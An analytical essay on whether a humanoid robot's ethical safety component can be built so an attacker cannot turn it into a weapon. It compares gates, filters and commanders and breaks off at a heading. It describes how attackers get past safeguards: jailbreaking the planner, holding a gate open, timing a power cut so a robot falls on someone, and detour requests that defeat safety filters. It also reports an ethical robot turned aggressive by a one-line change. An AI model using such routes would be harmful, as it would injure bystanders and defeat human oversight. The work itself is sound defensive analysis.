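# Can a humanoid robot's ethical safety component be built so that nobody can turn it into a weapon?

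## The component, the robot and the attacker

A humanoid robot has arms, a trunk and usually two legs, so it can work in rooms and with tools made for people. Companies have begun to offer such robots to households. The Norwegian-American firm 1X charges $20,000, or $499 a month, for its NEO. In *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, Mielnik (2026) expected the NEO to reach American homes towards the end of 2026, with human operators steering it at first. The Chinese company Unitree lists its H2, which is 1.8 metres tall and weighs 70 kilograms, at $29,900, according to the robotics news digest *Media Monitor* (2026).

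A machine of that size can hurt people. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the risks of AI that acts through a body, distinguishes accidental harm, such as a robot setting a full glass of milk on a tilted table, from purposeful harm, in which somebody deliberately uses the robot against a person. To prevent purposeful harm, some engineers propose a separate part inside the robot that checks the robot's actions and blocks the harmful ones. They want neither the robot's own AI nor an attacker to be able to turn this part into a weapon.

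Suppose a man owns a humanoid about the size of the H2 that cooks and carries the laundry. During a quarrel, he tells it to hit his brother. The AI that plans the robot's actions would normally refuse, but he has found a wording that gets round the refusal, and the AI issues the plan. The safety component blocks the blow. The owner thinks the robot should obey him because he paid for it, so he decides to get rid of the component. He has a garage, tools and an internet connection, and he can work on the robot every weekend.

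Most safety equipment, such as the guard on a table saw, protects users who generally want to be protected. This robot's safety component has a harder job because it has to work against the robot's owner.

People can disagree about what the component should block in borderline cases. Unitree, for example, promotes a newer model, the H2-X, with a video in which it fights off an intruder, though *Media Monitor* notes that the video never shows whether an operator was steering. An unprovoked assault on a family member is a simpler case, since hardly anyone would want the robot to carry it out, and it is enough to test whether the protection holds.

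### From a spoken order to a moving arm

Robot control usually runs in stages, from the abstract to the concrete. *An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose goal is to take a package to room 221. The control software breaks this goal into tasks, such as following the corridor and opening the door, and breaks the tasks into actions, such as raising the arm to the doorknob and turning the wrist.

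In a home humanoid, the top stage is the planner, typically a large AI model that turns the owner's words and the camera images into a plan. Below it, the motion controller turns each step of the plan into target positions, speeds or forces for the joints, and revises them many times a second to keep the robot balanced. The H2 has 31 degrees of freedom, meaning 31 separate ways its joints can move, and even a simple reach uses many of them. Each joint has a drive, the electronics that turn a motion command into current. The current produces torque in the motor, and this twisting force moves the limb.

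Some robots combine the upper stages in a vision-language-action model, a single network that turns images and words into movement commands. Perlo and colleagues think such models could sharply increase what robots can do. A robot built this way may have no readable plan for anyone to check.

The safety component could sit at several points along this chain. Between the planner and the motion controller, it would receive plans in something close to words, so a plan like "hit the man by the door" would be easy to judge. But anyone who takes over the motion controller can send the robot commands that were not in any plan, and these would not pass through the safety component.

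A safety component placed between the motion controller and the drives would receive every movement command, whichever program produced it. But the commands arrive as a stream of joint angles and torques, which may differ very little between a hug and a chokehold. To tell the two apart, the component would need information about where people are and what they are doing. This would have to come from cameras or other sensors, whose input an attacker can try to manipulate.

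The safety component would be hardest to bypass at the motor drives or their power supply, because no motor produces torque without current. From there, though, it could do almost nothing except cut the current. Moving the component closer to the motors therefore makes it harder to bypass but gives it less information to judge by. Glaser, Bodrova and Silver (2026), in *Concept and Prototype of an “Asimov Box” for Safeguarding Robots*, put their checker between the robot's language model and its actuators, and treat the human operator as a possible adversary.

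A safety part is also easier to bypass if it sits beside the control chain than if the commands pass through it. Vanderelst and Winfield's design sits beside the chain. The robot's controller submits a proposed behaviour to a checker, which sends back a signal that forbids or enforces it. That works while the controller obeys the signal, but someone who has rewritten the controller can make it skip the check. A part that physically carries the commands is harder to ignore, although somebody might still rewire its input or output. Adding a safety part also creates more boundaries between subsystems. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 89 studies of humanoid security and found that the problems gather at these boundaries.

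Speed also limits the choice. In one of Vanderelst and Winfield's laboratory set-ups, the checker ran about once a second, and a punch takes less than a second.

### What "ethics-critical" means

Engineers call a part safety-critical when its failure can injure someone. "Ethics-critical" is modeled on that term but has no settled definition in the standards. The nearest established terms are "ethical hazard" and "ethical harm" in BSI's *BS 8611:2023*, the British guidance on the ethical design of robots, which includes psychological and social hazards as well as physical ones. RAIN's *Principles for Safe Autonomous Systems*, a white paper on assuring autonomous robots, defines criticality as the level of assurance against failure that a component needs.

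The term has a narrower meaning here. An ethics-critical safety component ("the component") is the part of a robot that decides whether an action is acceptable and can prevent it. A camera system that recognises an assault but only logs it doesn't qualify, because it can't prevent the assault. An emergency stop button can prevent many actions, but it doesn't qualify either, because it doesn't decide which ones are acceptable. Harm here means physical harm to people.

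The ethical component needs rules, adequate information and a reliable way to stop things, but not a conscience. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, called his own robot an "ethical zombie". He wrote on Robohub that it could not choose how to behave and was compelled by harm-minimising rules he had hard-coded into it.

The idea began with weapons. The survey *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) credits the first implementation to Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who in 2009 described an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons. Arkin took the name from the device that keeps a steam engine within its limits. The governor was a separate module between the robot's control system and its actuators, and it checked any proposed use of lethal force against the laws of war, the rules of engagement and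 a test of proportionality. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026), which traces the idea from Arkin to the present, describes the governor as able to suppress, restrict or transform the lethal output. Arkin's design also required two-key permission before anyone could change the constraints that encoded the laws of war. He later adapted the governor for healthcare, where it monitored interactions between patients with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers.

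Winfield's group gave the component a way to look ahead. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes their "consequence engine", which intercepts the robot's choice of action, simulates every action open to the robot and scores the outcome for each party. In the paper's example, a person is walking towards a hole, and each party's outcome scores 0 for staying safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into the hole. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot carries on as usual. Otherwise the engine selects the action least bad for the person, even if that means bumping into them.

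Dennis and colleagues rebuilt this engine as a separate component to verify it with a model checker, a program that works through every possible run of another program. In a small simulated world, they proved that whenever the robot registered a person in danger and a safe path to that person, the person did not fall into the hole. They could not prove that nobody ever fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person, and then the person could fall in even though the component had made the right decisions.

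Vanderelst and Winfield then put an "Ethical Layer" of this type on a humanoid. They conceded that a designer could spread its functions through the rest of the control software, but gave five reasons for keeping it separate. A separate layer can follow one standard across many robots, check behaviour just before the robot carries it out, be verified on its own and keep a record for use after a failure. The fifth reason was adaptability, since different users might prefer different ethical settings. That made sense for a research robot whose users all meant well, but a supported way to change the settings is also the first thing the man in the garage would look for.

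Arkin's and Winfield's systems assess single actions or short plans, but more recent designs assess more than that. *Mechanical Conscience* proposes assessing whole courses of behaviour and keeping a running total of how far they stray from what is acceptable. This might help catch a harmful act made up of steps that each look harmless.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse

A maker who says that nobody can turn the safety component into a weapon could mean either of two things.

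The component claim is that nobody can use the component itself to cause harm. Even if the owner can make it output whatever he likes, none of its outputs can endanger his brother. The robot claim is that nobody can use the robot to cause harm once the component is out of action. If the owner removes the component or wires around it, the robot still cannot hit his brother.

Even if nobody can turn the component into a weapon, someone may still be able to turn the robot into one. If the component can only block commands, and the drives accept commands from any source, the owner can remove the component, reconnect the wires and have a robot with no restraint. The reverse can happen in a robot that will not move without its component but whose component can issue movements of its own. An attacker could then leave the component in place and take control of it.

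Both claims differ from the simpler claim that the component works when nobody has interfered with it. Menlo, a company that publishes an open-source humanoid design, says that the design implements safety constraints "at the hardware level" and that control policies pass through safety boundaries before they reach the robot. This describes an intact machine and doesn't address what happens after someone physically tampers with it.

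The best-known doubts come from Vanderelst and Winfield, two of the people who built such components. In a second paper, *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), they reported that changing one line of code in an ethical robot made it aggressive. Their explanation is that a machine that can predict what will hurt a person, in order to prevent it, also has what it needs to cause that harm. They concluded that preventing misuse is "beyond the scope of engineering" and needs legislation. The experiment is strong evidence against the component claim for a component like theirs, which can enforce actions and whose code the attacker can edit. It is much weaker evidence about a component without those two features. They did not test the robot claim, but they judged that making a robot authenticate its rules with a secure server or shut down would be unlikely to deter determined designers or hackers.

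### Stoppable, weaponisable, and by whom

A robot is stoppable if a successful attacker can only make it stop working, as when the owner pulls out the component and the robot will not move again. A robot is weaponisable if a successful attacker can make the robot, or the component itself, cause harm of the attacker's choosing, as when the owner pulls out the component and the robot hits his brother when told to.

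This sense of weaponisation is wider than the industry's. In an open letter of October 2022, which The Robot Report published, robot makers described weaponisation as "adding weapons to robots". But a 70-kilogram robot can be used as a weapon with nothing added. A stoppable robot also has a drawback, since a person who relies on it to get out of bed loses that help when someone disables it. Most people would still accept that loss if the alternative were an assault.

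One attacker may only be able to stop a robot that another can turn into a weapon. It therefore helps to define the attackers, and four are enough.

The remote intruder attacks over a network without touching the robot, for example through the link that operators use to steer it or the channel that delivers software updates. A robot that a company's staff can drive from an office is designed to accept commands from outside. This attacker is worrying mainly because he could target many robots, since a flaw in one is probably present in every robot of that model. RAND, an American policy research organisation, warns that highly capable AI combined with mobile, dexterous robots could create a "systemic vulnerability".

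The ordinary user has the robot's voice interface and app but no tools or special knowledge, so he can only talk to the robot. Perlo and colleagues report that jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that an AI model's trained refusals fail, works on robots that run on language models. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) describes the effort to align AI with human values as "falling dangerously short" in robots. The safety component is best suited to this attacker, because he can corrupt the robot's plan but has no control over the part that checks it.

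Another attacker has ten minutes alone with the robot, and could be a guest, a cleaner or a dishonest repairer. Surve and colleagues call humanoids "perimeter-less" because they work outside secured facilities and people can walk straight up to them. Ten minutes is enough to open a cover, plug something in or swap in a part prepared beforehand, but not to do research. This attacker usually needs the robot to look normal afterwards.

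The owner with a workshop and no deadline is the man from the quarrel. He can take the robot apart, ruin it, buy another and try again, and he can replace any part he can get or make. If he publishes a method that works, people with far less skill may be able to repeat it, perhaps in ten minutes. At some point he is no longer attacking the robot but building a new one out of its motors and battery, which no component could prevent. Until then, a promise that "nobody" can turn the robot to harm has to hold against him.

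## Whether the component may only stop the robot or may also steer it

Once the man in the garage controls the component, he can make it output anything its circuits can produce. Whether he can use it to hurt his brother depends on the range of outputs its designers allowed.

The motion controller outputs a list with one number for each joint, which control engineers call the reference command, or u_ref. The component receives u_ref and sends a command u to the drives.

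A gate can only pass u_ref or withhold it:

u = s · u_ref, where s is either 0 or 1

However elaborate the component's assessment of the action, only the value of s affects the drives.

A safety filter replaces an unsafe command with the nearest command it computes to be safe:

u = the permitted command for which ‖u − u_ref‖² is smallest

The double bars measure how far apart two commands are by squaring the difference at each joint and adding up the squares. If the controller commands the elbow to turn at 2 radians a second, but a nearby person makes any speed above 1.2 unsafe, the filter sends 1.2. If u_ref is already safe, the filter passes it on unchanged.

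A commander issues its own commands and can disregard u_ref, so u can be anything the drives accept. Winfield's consequence engine is a commander because it can redirect the robot into somebody's path. The Asimov Box also has more power than a gate, since the commands that leave it are "possibly amended", according to Princeton University's *An Asimov Box for Safeguarding Robots* (2026).

An attacker who rewrites a filter's software can send the drives any command, because the rule that keeps u close to u_ref is part of that software and the wire to the drives can carry any numbers. A gate can be limited by its hardware instead. If it is a switch in the command line, it has no circuit that could compose a new command. This advantage disappears if the gate is a processor that reads u_ref and sends out a copy, because new software could make it send something else.

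### What a captured gate leaves to the attacker

An attacker who captures the gate can't send the motors any command that wasn't already on its way to them. If he holds s at 1, the robot does what it would do with no gate. To make a well-behaved robot hit someone, he needs the motion controller to command it, so he must also compromise something upstream, such as the planner.

The man in the garage is better placed because he has already found a wording that gets around the planner's refusal. Once he also holds the gate open, the robot hits his brother. The robot claim then fails, though the component claim still holds because the blow came from the planner.

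The attacker also controls when s drops to 0. He can wait until the robot is carrying a pan of hot oil or lifting someone out of bed. A humanoid that loses power while standing may also fall on whoever is next to it.

An attacker gains more if the gate can reopen. For example, a controller might send an arm four torque commands: +1, +1, −1, −1. The first two speed the arm up and the last two brake it, so it ends at rest. If the gate withholds the two braking commands, the arm keeps swinging. The controller never planned that movement, even though it issued every command that reached the motor.

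A latch limits this trick but doesn't eliminate it. A latching gate stays shut after its first refusal until someone resets it, so the attacker can choose only when it shuts. If the controller sends 100 commands in a second, the attacker has 101 possible outcomes, including the one in which the gate never shuts. A gate that can open and close freely could pass any of the 2^100 (about 10^30) possible selections of those commands. Most would produce useless twitching, which the motion controller would try to correct, but engineers can't test them all one by one as they can with 101 outcomes.

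Refusals can also steer a robot if it responds to each one by trying something else. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) describes software that asks a monitor for permission and proceeds with an alternative action after a denial. If a robot's planner offers five actions in turn, an attacker who controls the safety component can refuse the first four to select the fifth. An honest planner should offer only harmless actions, so the attacker gains little. But if the planner sometimes makes mistakes, he can keep refusing until it offers a harmful action. The remedy is to end the task after a refusal.

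### What a monitor that only halts can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, analysed monitors that watch a program step by step and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. A latching gate is the physical counterpart of such a monitor. Schneider showed that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are prohibitions where every violation happens at a definite step and nothing that follows can undo it. His example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file, and "Never strike a person" has the same form.

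Such a monitor can't enforce a rule that requires something good to happen. In another of Schneider's examples, a customer has paid, and the monitor can block everything the seller does except delivering, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller can stop acting.

Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics contains both kinds of rule. It forbids a robot to injure a human being or, "through inaction", to let one come to harm. A gate can enforce the ban on injury but not the duty to rescue, because it can only stop the robot from acting. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, points out that the inaction clause lets the robot be "morally proactive". His group needed a commander because it wanted a robot that would step between a person and a hole. A gate is enough to protect the brother from a punch, because it can forbid the punch.

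Schneider's result also means that extra restrictions never break a safety property. Designers can therefore put two gates in a row, so that u = s₁ · s₂ · u_ref, and the pair enforces the rules of both. If an attacker forces one gate open, the other can still block the blow. Two commanders in a row don't give this protection, because the one nearer the motors can overwrite whatever the other sends. But added restrictions make the robot less useful, and a gate that never opens satisfies every safety property while preventing the robot from doing any work.

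The result holds only if the monitor receives every relevant step, the program can't tamper with the monitor, and the monitor can stop what it guards. The last condition is harder to meet in a physical machine. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody may wait longer than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. Halting the program can't enforce this rule, because the clock keeps running.

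Basin and colleagues built a general theory around this difference between actions that a monitor can prevent and actions that it can only observe. In their example, a monitor can enforce a ban on logins for three time units after a failure because it can refuse the logins. It can't ensure that a delivery follows a request within three time units, because it can't stop time from passing. Similarly, a gate in a humanoid may detect that the robot is tipping over, but it can't stop the fall by refusing permission.

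Approving a whole plan in advance would be harder than checking each command as it passes. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) presents an impossibility theorem for any system that must decide, before a program runs, whether it will ever break a rule. A component that checks each command still has to predict a little, because it must block a punch before the fist is moving too fast to stop.

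Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, asked what a monitor could enforce if it could do more than halt. They compared four types:

- A truncation automaton can only halt the program, like a latching gate.
- A suppression automaton can also drop single actions, like a gate that reopens.
- An insertion automaton can halt the program or add actions of its own.
- An edit automaton can halt, drop and add, which makes it a commander.

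An edit automaton can provably enforce any property of a program's sequence of actions, provided its output only has to be equivalent to what a well-behaved program would have done. It holds back every action until the sequence is acceptable, then releases them all at once. For example, when a customer at a market takes apples, the automaton holds back that action until the customer pays, then releases both actions together.

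A robot can't work this way, because a torque command that the monitor holds back for half a second no longer fits the body's position. The stricter of Ligatti and colleagues' definitions suits robots better, because it requires the monitor to pass on acceptable actions at once, in step with the program. Under this definition, if the program might attempt any sequence of actions, all four types can enforce exactly the same rules, the safety properties.

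Letting the component insert commands changes what happens after the robot attempts something forbidden, but it doesn't let the component enforce any more rules. A component that can only block commands leaves the robot without one, while a component that can also insert them can replace the forbidden command with a better one. That may be very useful for a two-legged robot, but the designer has to accept a component that can move the robot by itself.

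### One changed line in an ethical robot

Vanderelst and Winfield showed what can go wrong with such a component by making a one-line change to their ethical robot. They used two Naos, humanoid robots 60 centimetres tall, in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. One Nao stood in for a human and the other was its assistant. Two marked positions served as buttons, one correct and one incorrect. The "human" walked towards one of them without knowing which was correct, but the assistant knew.

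About once a second, the assistant's Ethical Layer evaluated five possible actions, which were doing nothing, walking to the left or right button, and pointing to the left or right button. For each action, it predicted where both robots would end up. It inferred the human's goal from the direction the human was walking, and assumed the human would go wherever the assistant pointed. It also assumed the two robots would stop if their paths came within half a metre of each other.

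The layer then scored each outcome for the human:

q_h = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(d − t))), with β = 10 and t = 0.25

Here d is the distance in metres between the human's predicted final position and the incorrect button. Suppose the buttons are 2 metres apart. If the human ends up on the incorrect button, d is 0 and the exponent is −10 × (0 − 0.25) = 2.5. Since e^2.5 is about 12.2, the score is 1/13.2, or about 0.08. If the human ends up on the correct button, d is 2 and the exponent is −17.5, so the exponential term is almost zero and the score is almost exactly 1.

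The layer picked the action with the highest total score, q, and enforced it if the best and worst scores differed by more than 0.2. In the ethical version, q equalled q_h. When the human walked towards the incorrect button, doing nothing scored 0.08 and pointing to the correct button scored 1, so the assistant waved its arms and pointed. When the human was already going the right way, the assistant did not interfere.

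Vanderelst and Winfield then changed the line that computes q. When they replaced the human's score with the assistant's own, the assistant became competitive and went to the correct button itself, whatever the human did. When they changed q = q_h to q = −q_h, it became aggressive. The human losing now scored −0.08 and the human winning scored −1, so losing ranked higher. The gap was still 0.92, well above the threshold, and the layer enforced its choice as before. The assistant pointed to the wrong button if the human approached the correct one, and did nothing if the human was already approaching the wrong one.

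The experiment was small, and the "harm" was a lost game. Another robot played the human and was programmed to follow the pointing. But the helpful and harmful versions used the same code to track the human, predict the outcomes and control the arms.

The minus sign turned help into harm only because the layer could "prevent or enforce" an action. With the same minus sign, a gate that could only block commands would block helpful ones and pass harmful ones. If the planner above it proposed helpful commands, the robot would mostly stand still. It would point to the wrong button only if the planner proposed that.

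Part of Vanderelst and Winfield's argument still applies to gates. A gate that recognises harm accurately contains information about what hurts people, and an attacker upstream could extract it by submitting actions and noting which ones the gate blocks. This could help someone who wants to cause subtle harm, such as deceiving a patient about medication, but not the man in the garage, who already knows that a punch hurts.

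In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), Winfield wrote that two years earlier he had believed the benefits of ethical robots outweighed the risks, but that he was no longer sure. He worried about manufacturers who might build in behaviour that exploits customers, and about ethical settings that users or technicians could change. He considered hacking the most serious risk and imagined an attack on a whole fleet of driverless cars. He argued that explicit ethics makes robots "uniquely vulnerable" because it focuses their behaviour on a small number of rules, so an attacker has only those rules to change, whereas turning an ordinary robot into a weapon takes more work. The title of his 2025 talk shows that he still had doubts, and in the talk he said that no ethical robots were yet in real-world use.

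His argument is persuasive for components that can steer the robot. In a component that can only stop the robot, the same few rules control only refusals, so changing them removes the protection but doesn't give the robot a target.

A component that can steer the robot can also fail without being attacked. In one trial Winfield described in 2025, two proxy humans headed for danger at the same time. The ethical robot could change its decision every half second, and on many runs it switched back and forth between them. In one run it saved neither, though it could easily have reached one.

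### Seven safety filters and a Unitree G1

A safety filter seems like a sensible compromise, because it corrects the robot's commands without choosing its goals. In *Not an Accident*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well seven such filter algorithms hold up against a malicious user, in simulation and on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot.

The filters use a safety index, which in its simplest form is the distance the robot must keep from an obstacle minus its actual distance. When the robot is too close, the index is positive, and the filter requires the index to fall at a certain speed, which Bao and colleagues call the escape rate. Engineers must set this rate in advance, and both low and high settings can cause problems.

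A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. A robot's hand is moving at 1 metre a second and is 5 centimetres from someone's face. To stop in time, it must brake at 10 metres per second squared, and its joints can manage at most 12. If the filter is set to require only 4, the hand needs 12.5 centimetres to stop, so it hits the face even though the filter is working as designed. If the filter requires 15, no command can satisfy it. Only a setting between 10 and 12 works. If the hand starts 4 centimetres away instead, no setting works, because stopping in time would take 12.5 metres per second squared, which is more than the joints can manage.

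Bao and colleagues express the upper limit in general form. A filter can meet its demand only if

C − D − L ≥ 0

D is the escape rate that the filter requires. L is the rate at which the index would rise if the joints received no command. C is the largest correction the joints can make, calculated by multiplying each joint's maximum command by its effect on the index and adding the results. The reference command doesn't appear in the condition, so once the body is in a state where the sum in the condition is negative, even a controller with no harmful purpose can't send a command that meets the filter's requirement.

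In a humanoid, C changes with every posture. In one case the team examined, raising the escape rate prevented the failure at first, but raising it further brought the failure back. The part of the arm nearest the obstacle had switched between the wrist and the elbow, which differ in how much correction they can deliver. Four of the seven filters avoid the dead end by relaxing their demand when they can't meet it. They always produce a command, but it may not be enough to prevent a collision.

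The filters also compute only one step ahead, so a correction that is right for the current step may move the arm to a position where the next correction is impossible.

An attacker can exploit this with ordinary task requests. Bao and colleagues describe a hospital robot that is bringing medicine to a patient when a visitor asks it to fetch a glass of water. The robot can do either task safely, but the detour leaves its arm in a posture or at a speed from which the filter can't protect the rest of the original task. The attacker has to know the filter, its settings, the room and the robot's current task, and he can prepare by studying an identical robot at home. During the attack, he needs no more access than any other user.

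The team found such a request for each of the seven filters in simulated scenes with a single obstacle. They then repeated one randomly chosen attack per filter on the real G1, and the same kind of failure occurred each time. In the case they describe in detail, the arm completed its movement safely without the extra request but hit the obstacle when the request was added.

Bao and colleagues also measured how easy such requests are to find. In scenes they already knew to be vulnerable, an automated search found 3,277 harmful requests, 1.86 times the 1,760 that random guessing found with the same number of tries. The guessing result is more worrying, because about 35% of the random requests caused a failure. However, the team had chosen the scenes for their vulnerability, some failures were robots that got stuck, and the team says it doesn't know how common vulnerable situations are in practice,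 so the 35% doesn't show how often detours in general are dangerous.

The tests on the real robot used only its upper body and obstacles that did not move. In the single-obstacle scenes, the team placed the obstacle where the arm would pass on its way from the detour to the original goal. The arm would probably have hit it even without a filter. The experiment therefore shows that an intact filter can fail to protect people, but not that a filter can be a weapon. The stronger objection to filters is that they are wired so that an attacker who takes control of one can send the robot any command.

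A gate can't stop a fast hand within 5 centimetres either, and it would have to close earlier, while the hand is still well away from the person. This is simpler to get right than an escape rate for every posture, but it would interrupt the robot more often.

Bao and colleagues suggest that robots should refuse to insert new requests into tasks they have already scheduled, although this makes the robots somewhat less flexible. The researchers regard filters that look ahead and guarantee a way out as an open research problem. They also consider a monitor that halts the robot after a collision, and warn that an ordinary emergency stop can make a humanoid fall.

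### What a pure gate costs

The best argument for filters is that people want the robot to get its work done. A humanoid that sets the table will often have to reach past someone's arm. A filter can slow the hand or bend its path a little so that the robot can keep working, while a gate can only allow the movement or stop it. If a gate stops the robot several times during every meal, even an owner who has no wish to hurt anyone will look for a way to disable it. A gate that is too strict may therefore make more people want to remove it, and some of them may publish how they did it.

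Balance is a harder problem because a standing humanoid needs a new command many times a second. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) proposes a validator between a robot's planner and its motors, and notes that many robots' control loops run in under 10 milliseconds. That is too fast for a validator that has to consult an AI model over the internet. Withholding a command also affects the robot's balance, because a robot with one leg in the air needs the next command to put it down.

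The same difficulty arises in research on controllers that must respond at every clock tick. In *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (2016), the monitor may edit an input or output when necessary but may not block, delay or suppress one. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) describes a similar monitor for systems with continuous physical behaviour. This monitor must forward acceptable events unchanged, and it corrects the system's output only when a safety rule requires it.

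*Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) describes a monitor for the small computers that run pumps and valves in industrial plants. The monitor can send its own commands to the equipment when the controller fails to act correctly in time. The paper contrasts this with C², an earlier system that can only suppress commands. The monitor in *A process calculus approach to correctness enforcement of PLCs (full version)* (2020) also inserts actions "in full autonomy" when the controller can't act correctly. A monitor that can only suppress commands can't close a valve that a hacked controller has left open, or put down a humanoid's foot that the controller has left in the air.

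A robot can have both a filter and a gate, but the filter should come first so that the gate checks its output. In the reverse order, an attacker who takes control of the filter can send a command to strike straight to the drives. With the gate last, the filter can do the everyday work of slowing the hand and steering it round people, while the designers treat it as untrusted, like the planner. The gate closes only when a dangerous command gets through everything else. To make this robot hit his brother, the man in the garage would have to defeat the gate as well as the software above it.

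This works only if the gate can detect a blow without relying on the filter. If both use the same cameras, one false image can cause errors in both. Even when the gate detects a blow, it can still only withhold the command. A two-legged robot needs the same stream of commands to stay upright, so withholding them could make it fall.

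## Why stopping a two-legged robot can itself hurt someone

When a gate refuses a command, the robot has to end up in a safe state, meaning one it can be left in without anyone getting hurt. Factory engineers usually achieve this by switching off the motors, but that makes a two-legged robot start to fall.

### Stop categories and safe torque off

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for machines' electrical equipment, defines three ways to stop a machine. Suppose a factory robot arm is swinging a box towards a shelf when someone presses a stop button.

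- In a category 0 stop, the machine cuts power to the motors at once. The arm coasts until friction or a mechanical brake stops it.
- In a category 1 stop, the motors keep their power while the controller slows the arm to a standstill. Then the machine cuts the power.
- In a category 2 stop, the controller slows the arm in the same way but leaves the power on, so the motors can hold the arm and the box where they are.

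An emergency stop has to be category 0 or category 1, so it always ends with the power off.

The usual way to cut the power is a drive function called safe torque off. A typical joint motor has three windings, and it turns because the drive feeds them currents that rise and fall in sequence. Six transistors in the drive make these currents by switching on and off thousands of times a second. Safe torque off blocks the switching signals. The drive may still be live, but it can't produce the rotating magnetic field that turns the motor.

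Safe torque off seems to suit the component because its signal has only two states, like the gate's s, and neither commands a movement. Even if two transistors short-circuit while the function is active, a permanent-magnet motor can only jerk through part of a turn. But a motor without torque can't hold anything in place, so it gives way to whatever pushes it, including gravity.

### Why an arm can lose power and a humanoid can't

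Cutting the power works well for a robot arm bolted to the floor. The floor carries its weight, and many arms have a spring-loaded brake in each joint that an electromagnet holds open. When the power goes off, the spring closes the brake and the arm freezes in a position it can hold for a week.

A standing humanoid has to keep its centre of mass above the area enclosed by its feet, so its controller constantly makes small corrections. During a normal step, the centre of mass is often outside the one foot on the ground, and the robot relies on the next step to catch itself. According to *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group at the engineering association IEEE, braked joints and no power are a conventional safe state for a fixed arm, but engineers must assume that a humanoid locked in a pose is unstable.

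A category 0 stop on a walking humanoid may therefore do more harm than the hazard that prompted it, as Nathan Bivans of the robot-safety firm FORT Robotics argues in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*. A category 1 stop only postpones the fall, unless the robot uses its last seconds of power to reach a posture it can hold without power, such as sitting or lying down.

The remaining option is to stop and stay standing, which amounts to a category 2 stop. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a factory robot that does this. If someone breaks a light curtain or presses the emergency stop, the robot comes to a balanced standstill and can't move again until an operator acknowledges the stop. It also stands still if it loses communication. Its safe state is balanced standing rather than a "denergized collapse". Keeping the power on so the robot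 can balance is hard to reconcile with the rule that an emergency stop ends with the power off.

Commanding the robot to stand still is even less reliable against an attacker, because the robot can stand only while its motion controller, balance sensors and battery all work. If the man in the garage has taken over the motion controller, the robot can still hit the brother after the component commands it to stand still. The component would then have to cut the power, and the robot would fall.

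### How much energy a fall releases

The energy of a fall comes from the height that the centre of mass loses:

E = m · g · h

Here m is the robot's mass, g is 9.81 metres per second squared and h is the height of the centre of mass. For a 35-kilogram robot, about the weight of the Unitree G1, with its centre of mass at 0.7 metres:

E = 35 × 9.81 × 0.7 ≈ 240 joules

For a 70-kilogram robot like the H2, assuming a centre of mass at 0.9 metres:

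E = 70 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 620 joules

Drone rules offer a rough comparison because they limit how hard a falling machine may hit someone. In the United States, a small drone flown over people must not cause a worse injury than a rigid object delivering about 15 joules, or 34 joules under stricter operating conditions. The European Union limits one class of light drone to 80 joules to the head.

Not all of a robot's fall energy reaches the person underneath. The floor and the robot's own frame absorb some, and a robot lying down has its centre of mass perhaps 15 centimetres up, which lowers the 70-kilogram robot's 620 joules to about 515. A padded trunk also spreads the blow over more of the body than a drone does. Even so, the 70-kilogram robot would exceed the European head limit if it delivered 13% of its 620 joules, and the 35-kilogram robot would exceed it with a third of its 240. The comparison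 also leaves out what happens after the impact. Prather and Keller, who put the average humanoid at 66 kilograms, warn that one could slump onto pets, toddlers or elderly people and trap them.

### What an attacker gains by choosing the moment

If a latching gate cuts a biped's power when it shuts, an attacker may be able to hurt someone just by choosing the moment.

Suppose the man in the garage tells his robot to carry the laundry downstairs while his brother is standing at the bottom. Nothing in the request would make the planner refuse it, and every command that reaches the motors is harmless. Halfway down, the man makes the gate shut. A 70-kilogram robot falling down a staircase 2.7 metres high can release up to another 1,850 joules. A robot bending over a child is dangerous to stop because the child is already underneath it. If the robot is lifting a patient, the patient falls too,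 possibly with the robot on top.

An attacker may not need to take control of the safety component. If he can get the planner to propose a blow while the robot is on the stairs, the intact component will block the blow and cut the power, and the robot will fall. An emergency stop button that cuts the power has the same weakness, and anyone can press it.

So a gate that cuts power to a standing biped fails the component claim. It is a crude weapon because the direction of the fall depends on the robot's posture and momentum, the attacker usually gets one try, and a healthy adult may be able to step aside. It is most dangerous to people who can't move away. It also suits a remote intruder who doesn't care who gets hurt. If the intruder stopped 10,000 robots at once, and each spent 1% of its time close enough to fall on someone, about 100 people would be at risk.

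How bad a given moment is can be estimated. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a monitor for this, which its developers ran on a Unitree G1. It starts from an emergency stop that triggers a fixed fallback controller instead of cutting the power. For any state x of the robot, such as its posture and speed, the quantity of interest is

p(x) = the probability that the fallback controller brings the robot from x to a safe resting position without a failure on the way

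A neural network learns to estimate this from data. The robot could then avoid states where p is low, or move through them slowly. This makes badly timed stops rarer, but the monitor can't create a safe stop where none exists. An attacker who could read the monitor's output would also know when to attack.

Random testing can easily miss such moments. In *Physical AI Safety* (2026), Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing a robot's authorisation at random points and comparing its behaviour with an approved exit plan. This is a sensible way to find common failures, but if one moment in a thousand is dangerous, a hundred random stops have about a 90% chance of missing it, while an attacker can wait for it.

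### Brakes and damped joints

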